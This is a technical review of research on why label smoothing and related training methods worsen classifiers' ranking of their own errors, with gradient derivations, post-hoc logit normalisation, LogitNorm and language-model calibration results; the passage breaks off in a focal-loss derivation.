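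The three label-smoothing entries for the successful recipes may also be wrong. Xia and colleagues searched the original papers and public code for these models but could not confirm that they used label smoothing. If the entries are right, networks trained with label smoothing can still produce some of the best rankings on ImageNet. If they are wrong, two of the three successful recipes use no method that softens labels, while all four weaker recipes use at least one. The table would then be evidence for, rather than against, soft labels as a cause of poor rankings.

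Cattelan and Silva's results fit the view that the entries are wrong. Normalisation did not help the three models they tested from the successful group, while it did help torchvision's ViTs. But this is evidence only if one already accepts that label smoothing causes the poor rankings that normalisation repairs.

To measure the effect of pretraining, Galil and colleagues compared eight pairs of DeiT III models, which they describe as identical except that one of each pair was pretrained. The pretrained models' AUROC was only 0.16 percentage points higher. According to their table, however, the pretrained models used label smoothing without mixup, and the others used mixup without label smoothing. The small difference could therefore be the sum of several effects that partly cancel out.

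A gain from normalisation does not prove that a network learned from soft labels. Normalisation also gave the best ranking for a VGG19 that Cattelan and Silva trained on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, using only random cropping and flipping to vary the images.

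## Label smoothing on its own: controlled experiments and the gradient explanation, 2024 to 2025

The pretrained classifiers with poor rankings differ in many settings at once, so comparing them cannot show how much of the damage comes from label smoothing. In a study presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Xia and colleagues trained their own networks and changed only α, the strength of the smoothing. They also offer an explanation of why label smoothing would reduce the confidence of right predictions more than that of wrong ones. The loss of information about difficulty does not explain this difference.

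### Changing only the strength of the smoothing

In the main experiments, ResNet-50 and ViT-S-16, a small vision transformer, classified ImageNet photographs. DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network, labelled street scenes filmed from a car, taken from the Cityscapes dataset. In segmentation, every pixel has its own prediction and MSP, so a selective classifier can leave part of a picture unlabelled, such as a blurred edge between the road and the pavement.

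Label smoothing worsened selective classification for all three networks. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed this, because selective risk at full coverage was sometimes lower with label smoothing than with cross-entropy. But risk fell faster with cross-entropy as coverage decreased, so cross-entropy did better at low coverage.

The difference matters most to users who need low error rates. If at most 1% of answers may be wrong, the label-smoothed ImageNet networks can answer almost nothing, because more than 1% of even their most confident predictions are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold further hardly helps. Zhu and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10 that the harm was concentrated among the most confident predictions.

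Xia and colleagues also mixed ImageNet's test photographs with ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes. A network trained on photographs misclassifies many drawings, and a useful confidence score should lead it to reject most of those. At 10% coverage, the ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy misclassified 6.4% of the sketches it accepted, compared with 27.4% for the one trained with label smoothing at α = 0.3.

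That comparison uses three times the common α of 0.1, so a network trained with the common value is unlikely to show a difference this large. The two percentages also cover only the accepted sketches, and the error rate over all accepted images may be very different. Still, more than a quarter of the sketches that the network would have labelled without help were labelled wrongly.

Changing one setting at a time removes most, but not all, of the doubts about the pretrained models. The best learning rate or length of training may differ between smoothed and one-hot labels, so a shared recipe may slightly favour one of them. Many published recipes also combine label smoothing with mixup, CutMix and heavy augmentation. The experiments show that label smoothing is harmful by itself, but its effect when combined with these methods could be larger or smaller.

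### Smaller experiments and data other than images

Besides the CIFAR-100 and tabular experiments described earlier, the study tested a text classifier trained on film reviews. Label smoothing harmed selective classification there too, so the problem is not limited to images.

However, the evidence from tables and text is much weaker than the evidence from images. The tabular and film-review experiments all used α = 0.6, an extreme setting that hardly anybody would choose in practice. They therefore show the direction of the effect on these kinds of data, but give little idea of its size at normal settings.

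### Why a perfect fit would do no harm

A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would turn each true probability P into (1 − α)P + α/K. This preserves the order of the probabilities, so by Chow's rule the network would be as good a selective classifier as one that output the true probabilities. Xia and colleagues conclude that the harm must come from the network's failure to fit the smoothed targets perfectly.

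"Perfect fit" here means matching the true class probabilities of every possible image. Matching the training labels is much easier and would not determine how the network ranks new images.

A small calculation shows how an imperfect fit could matter. The log-odds of a prediction are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the MSP. They rank predictions in the same order as the MSP but make differences between values near 1 easier to see. The table gives the log-odds that a perfectly fitted network would have under each kind of label, with α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes.

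| True probability of the predicted class | Log-odds with one-hot labels | Log-odds with smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.10 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.19 |

Smoothing reduces the difference in log-odds between true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 only from 0.41 to 0.36, but it reduces the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 from 2.31 to 0.09. If the network's log-odds are then off by 0.1, a prediction with a 1% chance of being wrong can rank above one with a 0.1% chance. With one-hot labels, the log-odds would have to be off by more than twenty times as much for the same swap to happen.

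This would put the damage near the top of the ranking, where the experiments found it. But the calculation does not account for the possibility that a label-smoothed network also makes smaller errors in its log-odds. Random errors would also only make the ranking noisier, whereas the gradient explanation suggests that label smoothing favours wrong predictions over right ones.

### Deriving the suppression gradient

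The gradient of the loss on a logit measures how fast the loss rises as that logit rises. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient pushes the logit down and a negative one pushes it up. Xia and colleagues compared the gradients under smoothed and one-hot labels for the same network outputs. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let y′ be any label whose entries add up to 1. The loss is −Σₖ y′ₖ ln pₖ. Since ln pₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), it can be rewritten as ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ y′ₖzₖ.
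2. The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is the softmax probability pₖ, and the derivative of the second is −y′ₖ. The gradient on logit k is therefore pₖ − y′ₖ.
3. With the one-hot label y, the gradient is pₖ − yₖ. With the smoothed label, it is pₖ − (1 − α)yₖ − α/K.
4. Subtracting the first from the second leaves αyₖ − α/K.

This difference is the suppression gradient. It depends on the label but not on the network's confidence, because the probability pₖ cancels out.

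The suppression gradient on the max logit is α − α/K when the prediction is right (yₖ = 1 for the predicted class) and −α/K when it is wrong (yₖ = 0). Label smoothing therefore pushes the max logit down when the network is right and very slightly up when it is wrong.

The loss itself can be written in a way that makes the reason plain:

label-smoothing loss = cross-entropy + α(z_true − z̄)

Here z_true is the logit of the true class and z̄ is the average of all the logits. Label smoothing amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the true class's logit. The true class has the max logit only when the prediction is right, so the penalty applies to the max logit for correct predictions but not for wrong ones.

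Images do not always determine their labels. Suppose that two similar photographs show a dog beside a ball, and one has the label "dog" and the other "tennis ball". For an input of this kind, let P_error be the probability that the predicted class differs from the label. Averaging the suppression gradient over the possible labels gives, for the max logit,

α(1 − P_error) − α/K

Xia and colleagues' central argument is that label smoothing suppresses the max logit more strongly when the prediction is more likely to be right.

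### The gradients with 1,000 classes

With K = 1000 and α = 0.1, the suppression gradient on the max logit is 0.0999 for a right prediction and −0.0001 for a wrong one. In the averaged form, it is 0.0999 at P_error = 0, 0.0499 at P_error = 0.5 and 0.0099 at P_error = 0.9.

The next table adds these values to the ordinary gradient for four training examples with one-hot labels before smoothing.

| Prediction on the training example | Cross-entropy gradient | Suppression gradient | Label-smoothing gradient |
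|---|---|---|---|
| Right, MSP 0.50 | −0.5000 | 0.0999 | −0.4001 |
| Right, MSP 0.99 | −0.0100 | 0.0999 | 0.0899 |
| Wrong, MSP 0.50 | 0.5000 | −0.0001 | 0.4999 |
| Wrong, MSP 0.99 | 0.9900 | −0.0001 | 0.9899 |

Cross-entropy still pushes up the max logit of the confident right prediction, while label smoothing pushes it down. For wrong predictions, the two losses give almost the same gradient. Both push the max logit of a confident error down hard, about eleven times as hard in the last row as label smoothing does for the confident right prediction in the second row. Label smoothing therefore adds a downward push for right predictions and no comparable extra push for wrong ones, but it does not make training reward errors.

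The MSP depends on the differences between logits, so the value of −0.0001 alone understates the effect on wrong predictions. If a training step moves each logit directly by −η times its gradient, label smoothing reduces a right prediction's lead over every rival by ηα compared with cross-entropy. For a wrong prediction, it increases the predicted class's lead over the true class by ηα, because it suppresses the true class's logit. The predicted class's leads over all the other classes are the same as under cross-entropy.

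Compared with cross-entropy, the same step therefore lowers the MSP of correct predictions and raises the MSP of wrong ones, and both changes make the ranking worse. *MaxSup* (2025), which proposes a different training penalty, gives a similar account of the loss.

The number of classes changes how the suppression is divided between right and wrong predictions. With two classes and α = 0.6, as in the experiments on tabular data and film reviews, the suppression gradient on the max logit is 0.3 for a right prediction and −0.3 for a wrong one. The effect on the lead is still α, but label smoothing pushes the max logits of wrong predictions up as strongly as it pushes those of right predictions down.

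### Right and wrong predictions with the same MSP

If label smoothing suppresses the max logit mainly when a prediction is right, then wrong predictions in the trained network should have higher max logits than right ones with the same MSP. Xia and colleagues compared such predictions and found this pattern in the label-smoothed networks.

Two predictions can have the same MSP and very different max logits because the MSP also depends on the other logits. For example, with 1,000 classes and logits that average zero, the MSP is about 0.60 if the max logit is 7.3 and the other 999 are equal. The remaining probability is then spread evenly over 999 classes. The MSP is also about 0.60 if the max logit is 12, another logit is 11.6 and the rest are close to zero, but then nearly all the remaining probability falls on one class.

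The logits therefore contain information about errors that the MSP does not, so post-hoc logit normalisation can improve these networks' rankings. With only two classes, the logits have no such extra information, because the MSP fixes the gap between them and inputs with the same MSP can differ only by a constant added to both logits.

The observation supports the gradient explanation, since the pattern has the predicted direction and was far from obvious beforehand. The evidence is still indirect, because it concerns the finished network and does not show that the suppression gradient produced the pattern. It also compares max logits among predictions with equal MSP, while the problem to explain is why the MSP itself ranks predictions badly.

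### From one gradient to a whole training run

The derivation compares two losses at a single point, with the same network outputs. But networks trained with the two losses diverge from the first training step, and from then on they have different logits, errors and gradients. An effect that looks harmful at one step may disappear or grow over thousands of steps.

Even with label smoothing, the averaged gradient at any single moment in training still separates two inputs in the right direction. Suppose a network gives two images the same MSP of 0.8, but its prediction is right with probability 0.95 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The average cross-entropy gradients on their max logits are −0.15 and 0.30, so training raises the first logit and lowers the second. With label smoothing (α = 0.1 and K = 1000), the gradients are −0.055 and 0.350. The logits still move in the same directions,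 but the difference between the gradients shrinks from 0.45 to 0.405, a factor of 1 − α.

A 10% slowdown is a modest effect compared with error rates that make a network nearly useless at a 1% target. Moreover, if the network could adjust the logits for each kind of image independently, the separation would continue until both kinds reached their smoothed targets, which are in the right order. The suppression gradient is what moves the targets from P to (1 − α)P + α/K, so it cannot by itself explain why a network's ordering ends up worse than that of the targets.

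The missing part must lie in how a network generalises. Training changes weights, and one weight affects the logits of many images, including images the network has never seen. One possibility is that features typical of a class occur in many training images that the network gets right, so label smoothing suppresses them most, while misleading features occur more often in images the network gets wrong and are suppressed less. A new image with a misleading feature could then keep a high logit for the wrong class. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the gradient formula, which contains logits and labels but no features or weights.

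### The need for training errors

The gradient explanation also depends on the training images that the network gets wrong or fits poorly. When labels are one-hot before smoothing, every correct prediction receives the same suppression, α − α/K, whether the image is easy or hard, and only wrong predictions receive less. If a network classifies 99.9% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images correctly, only 50 images receive less suppression.

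Large networks commonly reach such accuracies on the CIFAR training sets. They make many more training errors early on, and those could have a lasting effect, but later training leaves ample opportunity to undo it. The explanation therefore predicts less harm on CIFAR-10 than on a harder dataset, but Zhu and colleagues found much more harm on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

The argument fits ImageNet better, because a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way still misclassifies a considerable share of its augmented training images at the end of training, so the suppression continues to differ between right and wrong predictions. The confidence ceiling fits the larger harm on CIFAR-10. Each explanation may therefore account for part of the harm, in proportions that differ between datasets, but neither Xia and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues measured those proportions.

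The overall harm seemed weaker on tabular data than on images. This is harder to explain, because small tables with noisy labels usually leave many training errors and α = 0.6 makes the suppression six times as strong as usual. The network may come closer to the ideal fit on a small problem with few input variables, and under that fit smoothing does not change the order of predictions by confidence.

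Theoretical work on the end of training does little to support the gradient argument. *Cross Entropy Versus Label Smoothing* examines neural collapse, a state in which the hidden-layer vectors of each class shrink to a single point and the points for different classes lie equally far apart. When classes have shrunk to the same degree, their spacing is closer to equal in networks trained with label smoothing than in those trained with cross-entropy. The paper also derives the exact minima of both losses in a simplified model where each training image's vector can lie anywhere. At such a minimum, all training images of a class have the same logits and are classified correctly, so the suppression is the same for all of them. The model therefore cannot explain what separates right from wrong predictions on new images.

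A more direct test would smooth the labels of only the training images the network currently classifies correctly and, in a second run, only the ones it currently gets wrong. If the gradient explanation is right, the first run should still damage the ranking, because it keeps the extra push on correct predictions. If uniform compression is enough to cause the harm, a penalty that treats correct and wrong predictions alike should damage the ranking about as much as ordinary label smoothing does.

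### Label smoothing in language models

This question remains open, most importantly for language models. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary, so training it resembles training a classifier with a very large number of classes. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, tends to make it overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng tried label smoothing as a remedy in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*.

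They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B on three instruction datasets, both with ordinary labels and with label smoothing (α = 0.1), then tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, after fine-tuning on the Tulu3Mixture dataset. The first figure in each cell is without label smoothing and the second is with it.

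| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% → 60.3% | 9.6% → 2.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% → 64.6% | 5.0% → 1.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% → 53.1% | 34.1% → 2.0% |

The ECE fell in all 27 combinations of model, instruction dataset and test, while accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points. (On one test, two models have identical figures to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.) These results are at least as strong a case that label smoothing improves calibration as the one Müller and colleagues made for image classifiers in 2019.

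Its main results also leave out AUROC and risk–coverage curves, and report only accuracy and calibration errors. They cannot show whether a model makes more mistakes after label smoothing when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. The image experiments give good reason to check this.

The gradient explanation, if correct, gives a further reason for concern. A sentence can usually continue in several ways, so even an excellent model often fails to predict the next token of its training text. The chance of error also varies widely by position. The next word is almost certain after "the capital of France is" but nearly open at the start of a new sentence. The suppression would vary with the chance of error, and this variation would not fade as it does when an image classifier learns its whole training set. Gemma2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so with α = 0.1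 the term α/K is less than a millionth, and the suppression is practically 0.1 times the chance of being right.

It is unclear whether this carries over to answering questions. The training acts on every token of an answer, while confidence on MMLU is spread over a few answer choices. A model could rank tokens less well and still be less confident on the questions it tends to get wrong.

Among LLaMA3 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters, label smoothing improved calibration less in the smaller models. Huang and colleagues explain this by a limit on how confident a small model can be. Each logit is the dot product of the model's hidden vector and a vector for the token, so if the hidden vector's entries are bounded, having fewer entries limits the model to smaller logits. A large vocabulary also spreads some of the probability over more tokens. A small model with a large vocabulary may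 therefore be unable to put nearly all its probability on one token, which leaves little overconfidence for label smoothing to correct.

Gemma2-2B does not fit this pattern easily, since it is small and has the largest vocabulary, yet gained a lot. Huang and colleagues attribute its gain partly to a built-in cap on its logits, though a cap would seem to restrict confidence further.

### Later work on ranking

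Most later work still treats label smoothing as a calibration method. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes it as particularly effective against overconfidence. *probly* (2026) presents a software library of methods for estimating uncertainty. The library lists label smoothing among its calibration methods, and its benchmark uses a smoothing strength of 0.1.

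*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) is an exception. It examines ranking directly, though for a different purpose. It uses items labelled by many people, who often disagree, and tests whether a model is more uncertain about the items with more disagreement. It measures the model's uncertainty by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes.

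The correlation between entropy and human disagreement was 0.487 with ordinary one-hot labels and between 0.446 and 0.489 with label smoothing, depending on the strength. Yet label smoothing brought the model's probabilities closer to the distribution of human answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two fell from 0.226 to 0.175 at α = 0.2. As with calibration and error detection, label smoothing improved the probabilities on average without improving their ranking of examples by uncertainty.

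The paper's explanation is that every smoothed label has the same entropy, so the labels contain no information about which items are ambiguous. Labels built from many people's answers do contain this information, and the correlation kept improving up to about 50 answers per item.

The paper describes its result as consistent with that of Xia and colleagues, but the result supports theirs only weakly. Their experiments found that label smoothing makes the ranking worse, while here ranking quality stayed about the same or fell slightly. Human disagreement is also a different target from the model's own errors, because a model can be wrong about an item on which everyone agrees, and it counts as right if it picks the most popular answer to a disputed item.

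## Why normalising the logits restores the ranking, and when it does not

Post-hoc logit normalisation can undo much of the harm from label smoothing. It divides a trained network's centred logits by their p-norm and uses the largest result as the confidence score. Xia and colleagues applied it to networks they had trained with and without smoothing. They tried values of p from 1 to 8 and kept the one with the lowest AURC on held-out data, such as 10,000 ImageNet photographs or 100 street scenes.

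Normalising the logits greatly improved selective classification for the label-smoothed versions of ResNet-50, ViT-S-16, DeepLabV3+ and the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, and brought ViT-S-16 and DeepLabV3+ close to their cross-entropy baselines. It made little difference for the networks trained with cross-entropy. An explanation of the method has to account for both results.

### Probability spread over unlikely classes

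The softmax gives even implausible classes some probability. On ImageNet, hundreds of these tiny probabilities can add up and lower the MSP noticeably, even if none of those classes is a likely alternative. Cattelan and Silva describe this as a form of underconfidence and argue that normalisation works by compensating for it.

They measured the effect in EfficientNet-B3. The classes ranked 100th and below together added about twice as much to the softmax's denominator as the runner-up, the class with the second-largest logit. In the sum inside the p-norm, the same classes added only 2.4% as much as the runner-up.

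A low temperature has a similar effect. The MSP at temperature T ranks inputs in the same order as a p-norm score with p = 1/T computed from the exponentials of the logits, so a larger p acts much like a lower temperature. Post-hoc normalisation differs mainly in using the logits themselves instead of their exponentials.

For example, suppose three classes have logits of 10, 8 and 6, and the other 997 have logits just below zero, so that the average is zero. The table shows how much these classes add to each sum, scaled so that the runner-up adds 1.

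| Score | Third class | The other 997 classes together |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| MSP at temperature 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Post-hoc normalisation, p = 5 | 0.24 | practically 0 |

In the ordinary MSP, the 997 implausible classes together count more than twice as much as the third class, which is a real alternative. The low temperature removes their influence, but it also removes most of the influence of the third class. Normalisation removes only the influence of the implausible classes, which Cattelan and Silva see as its advantage over temperature scaling.

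This account also explains why p = 2 works much worse than p = 5. In real networks, the small logits scatter around zero. Suppose the max logit is 9.1 and the other 999 follow a standard normal distribution. With p = 2, the 999 small logits make up about 92% of the sum inside the norm, so the score mostly reflects their scatter. With p = 5, they make up about 9%.

Cattelan and Silva did not show, however, that this discounting affects right and wrong predictions differently, as it must to improve the ranking.

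### A high max logit at the same MSP

Xia and colleagues observe that wrong predictions have higher max logits than right ones at the same MSP. They argue that normalisation restores the ranking by lowering the score of predictions whose max logit is high for their MSP.

Their mathematical support is a theorem they call Result 1. It applies to logits v that are all positive and not all equal, and to any p of at least 1. If every logit rises by the same amount η > 0, the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the normalised max logit falls:

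max(v + η) / ‖v + η‖ₚ < max(v) / ‖v‖ₚ

Dividing the top and bottom of the score by the max logit gives 1/(Σₖ (vₖ/v_max)^p)^(1/p), so the score depends only on the ratio of each logit to the largest. Adding the same positive number to every logit brings each ratio below 1 closer to 1, as when 2/4 becomes 4/6, so the sum grows and the score falls. With p = 2, the score is 0.87 for logits of 4, 2 and 1 but 0.77 for logits of 6, 4 and 3, although the MSP is 0.84 in both cases.

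But post-hoc normalisation centres the logits first, which cancels any uniform shift. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 get the same score as logits of 6, 4 and 3, because both sets become 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. The theorem also requires all the logits to be positive, which centred logits can't be because they add up to zero. The networks don't seem to produce large uniform shifts either. In the ResNet-50 trained with α = 0.2, the mean of an image's logits was about 0.003 and hardly varied between images.

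Xia and colleagues reply that only the few largest logits matter. In the same ResNet-50, p = 5 worked best, and fewer than ten logits had fifth powers much larger than the rest. Their exponentials, which determine the MSP, were also much larger. These top logits are positive, so the argument can be applied to them alone. If they all rise by the same amount while the other logits stay fixed, the MSP should increase very slightly and the normalised score should fall.

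A small calculation gives the same result. Suppose the max logit is 11.4, one rival has 9.1 and the other 998 classes are just below zero. Raising the top two logits by 1 increases the MSP from 0.900 to 0.906 and lowers the normalised score at p = 5 from 0.946 to 0.941. Xia and colleagues also grouped the ResNet-50's predictions by MSP. In almost every group, the normalised score fell as the max logit rose.

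With this reply, the explanation holds, but it now depends, like Cattelan and Silva's, on how much probability the unlikely classes receive. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas raising only the top few logits lowers the probability of every other class.

### Two descriptions of one pattern

An example that comes from neither paper shows how the explanations fit together. A network with 1,000 classes makes two predictions, both with an MSP of 0.9 and logits that average zero.

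- In the first prediction, the network spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 999 classes. The max logit leads each of them by ln(0.9/0.0001), or about 9.1. Since the logits average zero, the 999 must lie just below zero, and the max logit is about 9.1. The normalised score at p = 5 is about 1.00.
- In the second, the network gives 0.09 to one rival and spreads 0.01 over the other 998 classes. The max logit leads the rival by ln 10, or about 2.3, and the others by about 11.4. The max logit is therefore about 11.4 and the rival's is about 9.1. The normalised score is 11.4/(11.4⁵ + 9.1⁵)^(1/5), or about 0.95.

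The link between the max logit and the unlikely classes holds generally. For logits that average zero,

max logit = ln(MSP) − average of ln pₖ over all classes

With 1,000 classes, the average logit depends almost entirely on the unlikely ones. At a given MSP, a higher max logit therefore means that a typical unlikely class gets less probability and a few serious rivals get more. Normalisation changes the ranking in the same way whether it is described as raising the score of the evenly spread prediction, as Cattelan and Silva do, or as lowering the score of the prediction with a serious rival, as Xia and colleagues do.

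If this pattern is what damages the MSP's ranking, any score that puts the evenly spread prediction first should beat the MSP on an affected network, and any score that puts it second should do worse. Cattelan and Silva's results for EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose released training code includes label smoothing, let us test this. The table gives each score's value for the two example predictions, with temperature 0.5 and p = 5 where needed. It also gives each score's NAURC on two real networks, for which Cattelan and Silva tuned the temperature and p. Entropy has a minus sign so that a higher score always means more confidence.

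| Score | Spread evenly | Mostly on one rival | NAURC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | NAURC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 9.1 | 11.4 | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Negative entropy | −1.02 | −0.43 | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| MSP | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two largest probabilities | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| MSP at a tuned temperature | 0.99999 | 0.990 | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 9.1 | 2.3 | 0.194 | 0.205 |
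| Post-hoc normalisation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the two scores that favour the prediction with a rival are worse than the MSP, and the four that favour the evenly spread prediction are better. On VGG16, whose MSP already ranks well, no score is a real improvement. The agreement across all the scores on EfficientNet-V2-XL is good evidence that the pattern matters in that network, but it is an extreme case, and two networks are a small sample.

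The scores disagree if the network splits the 0.09 equally between two rivals. The normalised score falls further, to 0.93, although the max logit is still about 11.4. The MSP at temperature 0.5 rises from 0.990 to 0.995. The normalised score therefore also depends on the number of rivals, unlike the max logit or the gap between the two largest logits.

Label smoothing can produce the evenly spread pattern directly, because with α = 0.1 the smoothed label gives each wrong class 0.0001. A network that fitted these targets perfectly would never give any class a lower probability. At an MSP of 0.9, it could produce only the evenly spread prediction, so the max logit would add no information beyond the MSP. The differences that normalisation uses must therefore come from an imperfect fit, to which Xia and colleagues also attribute the damage to the ranking.

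### Information that the MSP leaves out

Normalisation uses only the logits, so when it brings a network close to its baseline, training can have erased only a small part of the information needed for the ranking. This limits the claim by Zhu and colleagues that methods such as label smoothing erase information about how hard each image is.

The loss of information that Müller and colleagues measured may still be real, because a network can lose detail that would help train a smaller network without losing the information needed to rank its own errors.

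Normalisation cannot restore the ranking when there are only two classes. The centred logits are then d/2 and −d/2, where d is the gap between the original logits, and the normalised score is 2^(−1/p) for every input (0.87 at p = 5). The scores therefore give no ranking, and the user has to keep the MSP. Xia and colleagues' experiments with tabular data and film reviews had two classes, so post-hoc normalisation cannot repair the harm they found there.

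### Where the repair falls short

For most networks trained with cross-entropy, normalisation brings little or no gain. Xia and colleagues explain this with the same measurement as before. In these networks, right and wrong predictions with the same MSP have similar max logits, so the max logit adds little information about the chance of error.

The VGG19 that Cattelan and Silva trained on CIFAR-100 is an exception. They also fine-tuned an EfficientNet-V2-XL with cross-entropy on Oxford-IIIT Pet, which contains photographs of cat and dog breeds, and normalisation again helped considerably, especially where few errors are acceptable. The EfficientNet is a less clear exception because it may have kept some effects of its earlier training. Cattelan and Silva's explanation can cover both networks, since it does not depend on why the unlikely classes receive too much probability.

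Normalisation also leaves some confident errors in place. Xia and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ with label smoothing (α = 0.2) and mapped its confidence over individual street scenes. The network was confident over large areas, and its confidence dropped abruptly near the edges of objects, so when it put an edge in the wrong place, it could be very confident about the misclassified pixels. Normalisation lowered the confidence of many of these errors, but not all.

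In one scene, a large group of misclassified pixels kept high confidence after normalisation. They lay mainly where the strip between two carriageways changed texture, and the correct label there was probably unclear. The network trained with cross-entropy was confidently wrong in much the same places. Normalisation can undo a distortion introduced by label smoothing, but there is little reason to expect it to help detect errors that a network trained without label smoothing also makes with high confidence.

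The need for labelled images is a smaller obstacle. A user needs some to check whether normalisation has made the ranking better or worse, but fewer than 100 were enough for Cattelan and Silva's CIFAR-100 network.

The normalised score lies between 0 and 1 for centred logits, but it is not a probability, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of being right. Cattelan and Silva also tried putting the normalised logits through a softmax, with a temperature tuned for AURC. The ECE was 10.8%, not much better than the ordinary MSP's 13.1%, and some networks went from underconfident to overconfident.

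### LogitNorm: normalisation during training

LogitNorm, the training loss that gave Cattelan and Silva the idea for their method, has a very different effect on error detection. Hongxin Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to reduce overconfidence, particularly on images from classes that a network has never seen. It replaces the cross-entropy loss with

−ln( exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / (τ‖z‖)) )

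where z_y is the true class's logit, ‖z‖ is the 2-norm of all the logits and τ is a constant. Unlike with ordinary cross-entropy, scaling up all the logits has no effect on this loss.

Zhu and colleagues tested LogitNorm on both CIFAR sets. Each cell below gives the cross-entropy baseline first and LogitNorm second. The NAURC values are derived from their other figures.

| Data and network | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | NAURC |
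|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.3% → 92.6% | 90.13% → 88.82% | 43% → 56% | 0.14 → 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.9% → 95.5% | 93.14% → 91.06% | 30% → 46% | 0.10 → 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.8% → 93.6% | 93.14% → 88.70% | 39% → 57% | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 73.3% → 71.7% | 84.91% → 79.56% | 66% → 73% | 0.22 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.8% → 79.1% | 88.50% → 82.23% | 57% → 66% | 0.16 → 0.26 |
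| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77.0% → 73.1% | 86.20% → 78.14% | 63% → 75% | 0.18 → 0.33 |

LogitNorm lowered both the accuracy and the AUROC of every network. It lowered the AUROC by 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-100, several times as much as label smoothing did, but it did less harm than label smoothing on CIFAR-10. The two methods also damaged different parts of the ranking. LogitNorm let more errors past a lenient threshold, raising the FPR95 by 7 to 18 points, whereas label smoothing hardly changed how many passed.

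Zhu and colleagues argue that methods for recognising unfamiliar images often harm error detection because the two tasks require rejecting different images. An error detector should reject a photograph that could equally show a cat or a dog, but a detector of unfamiliar images should accept it because both classes are familiar. Training a network to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones can therefore reduce the differences in confidence among the familiar ones. The argument is general, and they do not derive the effect of LogitNorm from it.

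Another possible reason is that LogitNorm's developers calculate the MSP from the raw logits. The overall size of these logits has no effect on the training loss but still affects the MSP, so the MSP may vary between images for reasons that have little to do with the chance of error. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with LogitNorm on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 58.7% with its raw logits and 4.1% with normalised ones. The raw probabilities can therefore be badly calibrated, but ECE does not measure how well either version ranks errors.

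Ding and colleagues (a different team from the 2019 study of AUROC and AURC) also found that LogitNorm squeezes the vectors in the last hidden layer into a few directions and draws them towards the origin. Their proposed successor, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance between an image's hidden vector and the boundaries that separate the predicted class from the others, rather than by the logits' norm. After 200 passes through the data, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 77.4% with ELogitNorm, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.5% with cross-entropy.

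ELogitNorm might suit error detection better than LogitNorm does, because it uses an image's distance from the class boundaries, and a network is most likely to misclassify images near them. Ding and colleagues did not test this, however. They measured only accuracy, calibration and the recognition of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, ELogitNorm raised the AUROC for recognising images very unlike the training classes from 77.8% to 84.5%, but slightly lowered it, from 80.3% to 79.7%, for images that resemble them. Misclassified images belong to the training classes, so the large gain on very different images is not evidence that ELogitNorm makes errors easier to detect.

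## Mixup and focal loss: how far the explanations carry over

Neither explanation of the harm from label smoothing applies unchanged to mixup or focal loss, because both explanations depend on how label smoothing changes the labels. It lowers the true class's target by the same amount for every training image. The uniform target sets the confidence ceiling, and lowering the true class's target produces the suppression gradient. Focal loss doesn't change the labels, and mixup softens them by a different amount for each blend and also changes the image. Researchers have studied how these two methods affect calibration much more than how they affect ranking.

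### The ideal output of focal loss

A network that minimises the expected cross-entropy outputs the true class probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that this fails for focal loss at every γ above 0. They also worked out what the ideal network outputs instead:

1. If class k has true probability Pₖ and the network gives it qₖ, the expected focal loss is −Σₖ Pₖ(1 − qₖ)^γ ln qₖ.
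2. The derivative with respect to qₖ is −Pₖ g(qₖ)/qₖ, where g(q) = (1 − q)^γ − γq(1 − q)^(γ−1) ln q.
3. The outputs must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another cannot lower the loss, so Pₖ g(qₖ)/qₖ has the same value for every class that receives any probability.
4. The true probabilities are therefore proportional to qₖ/g(qₖ).

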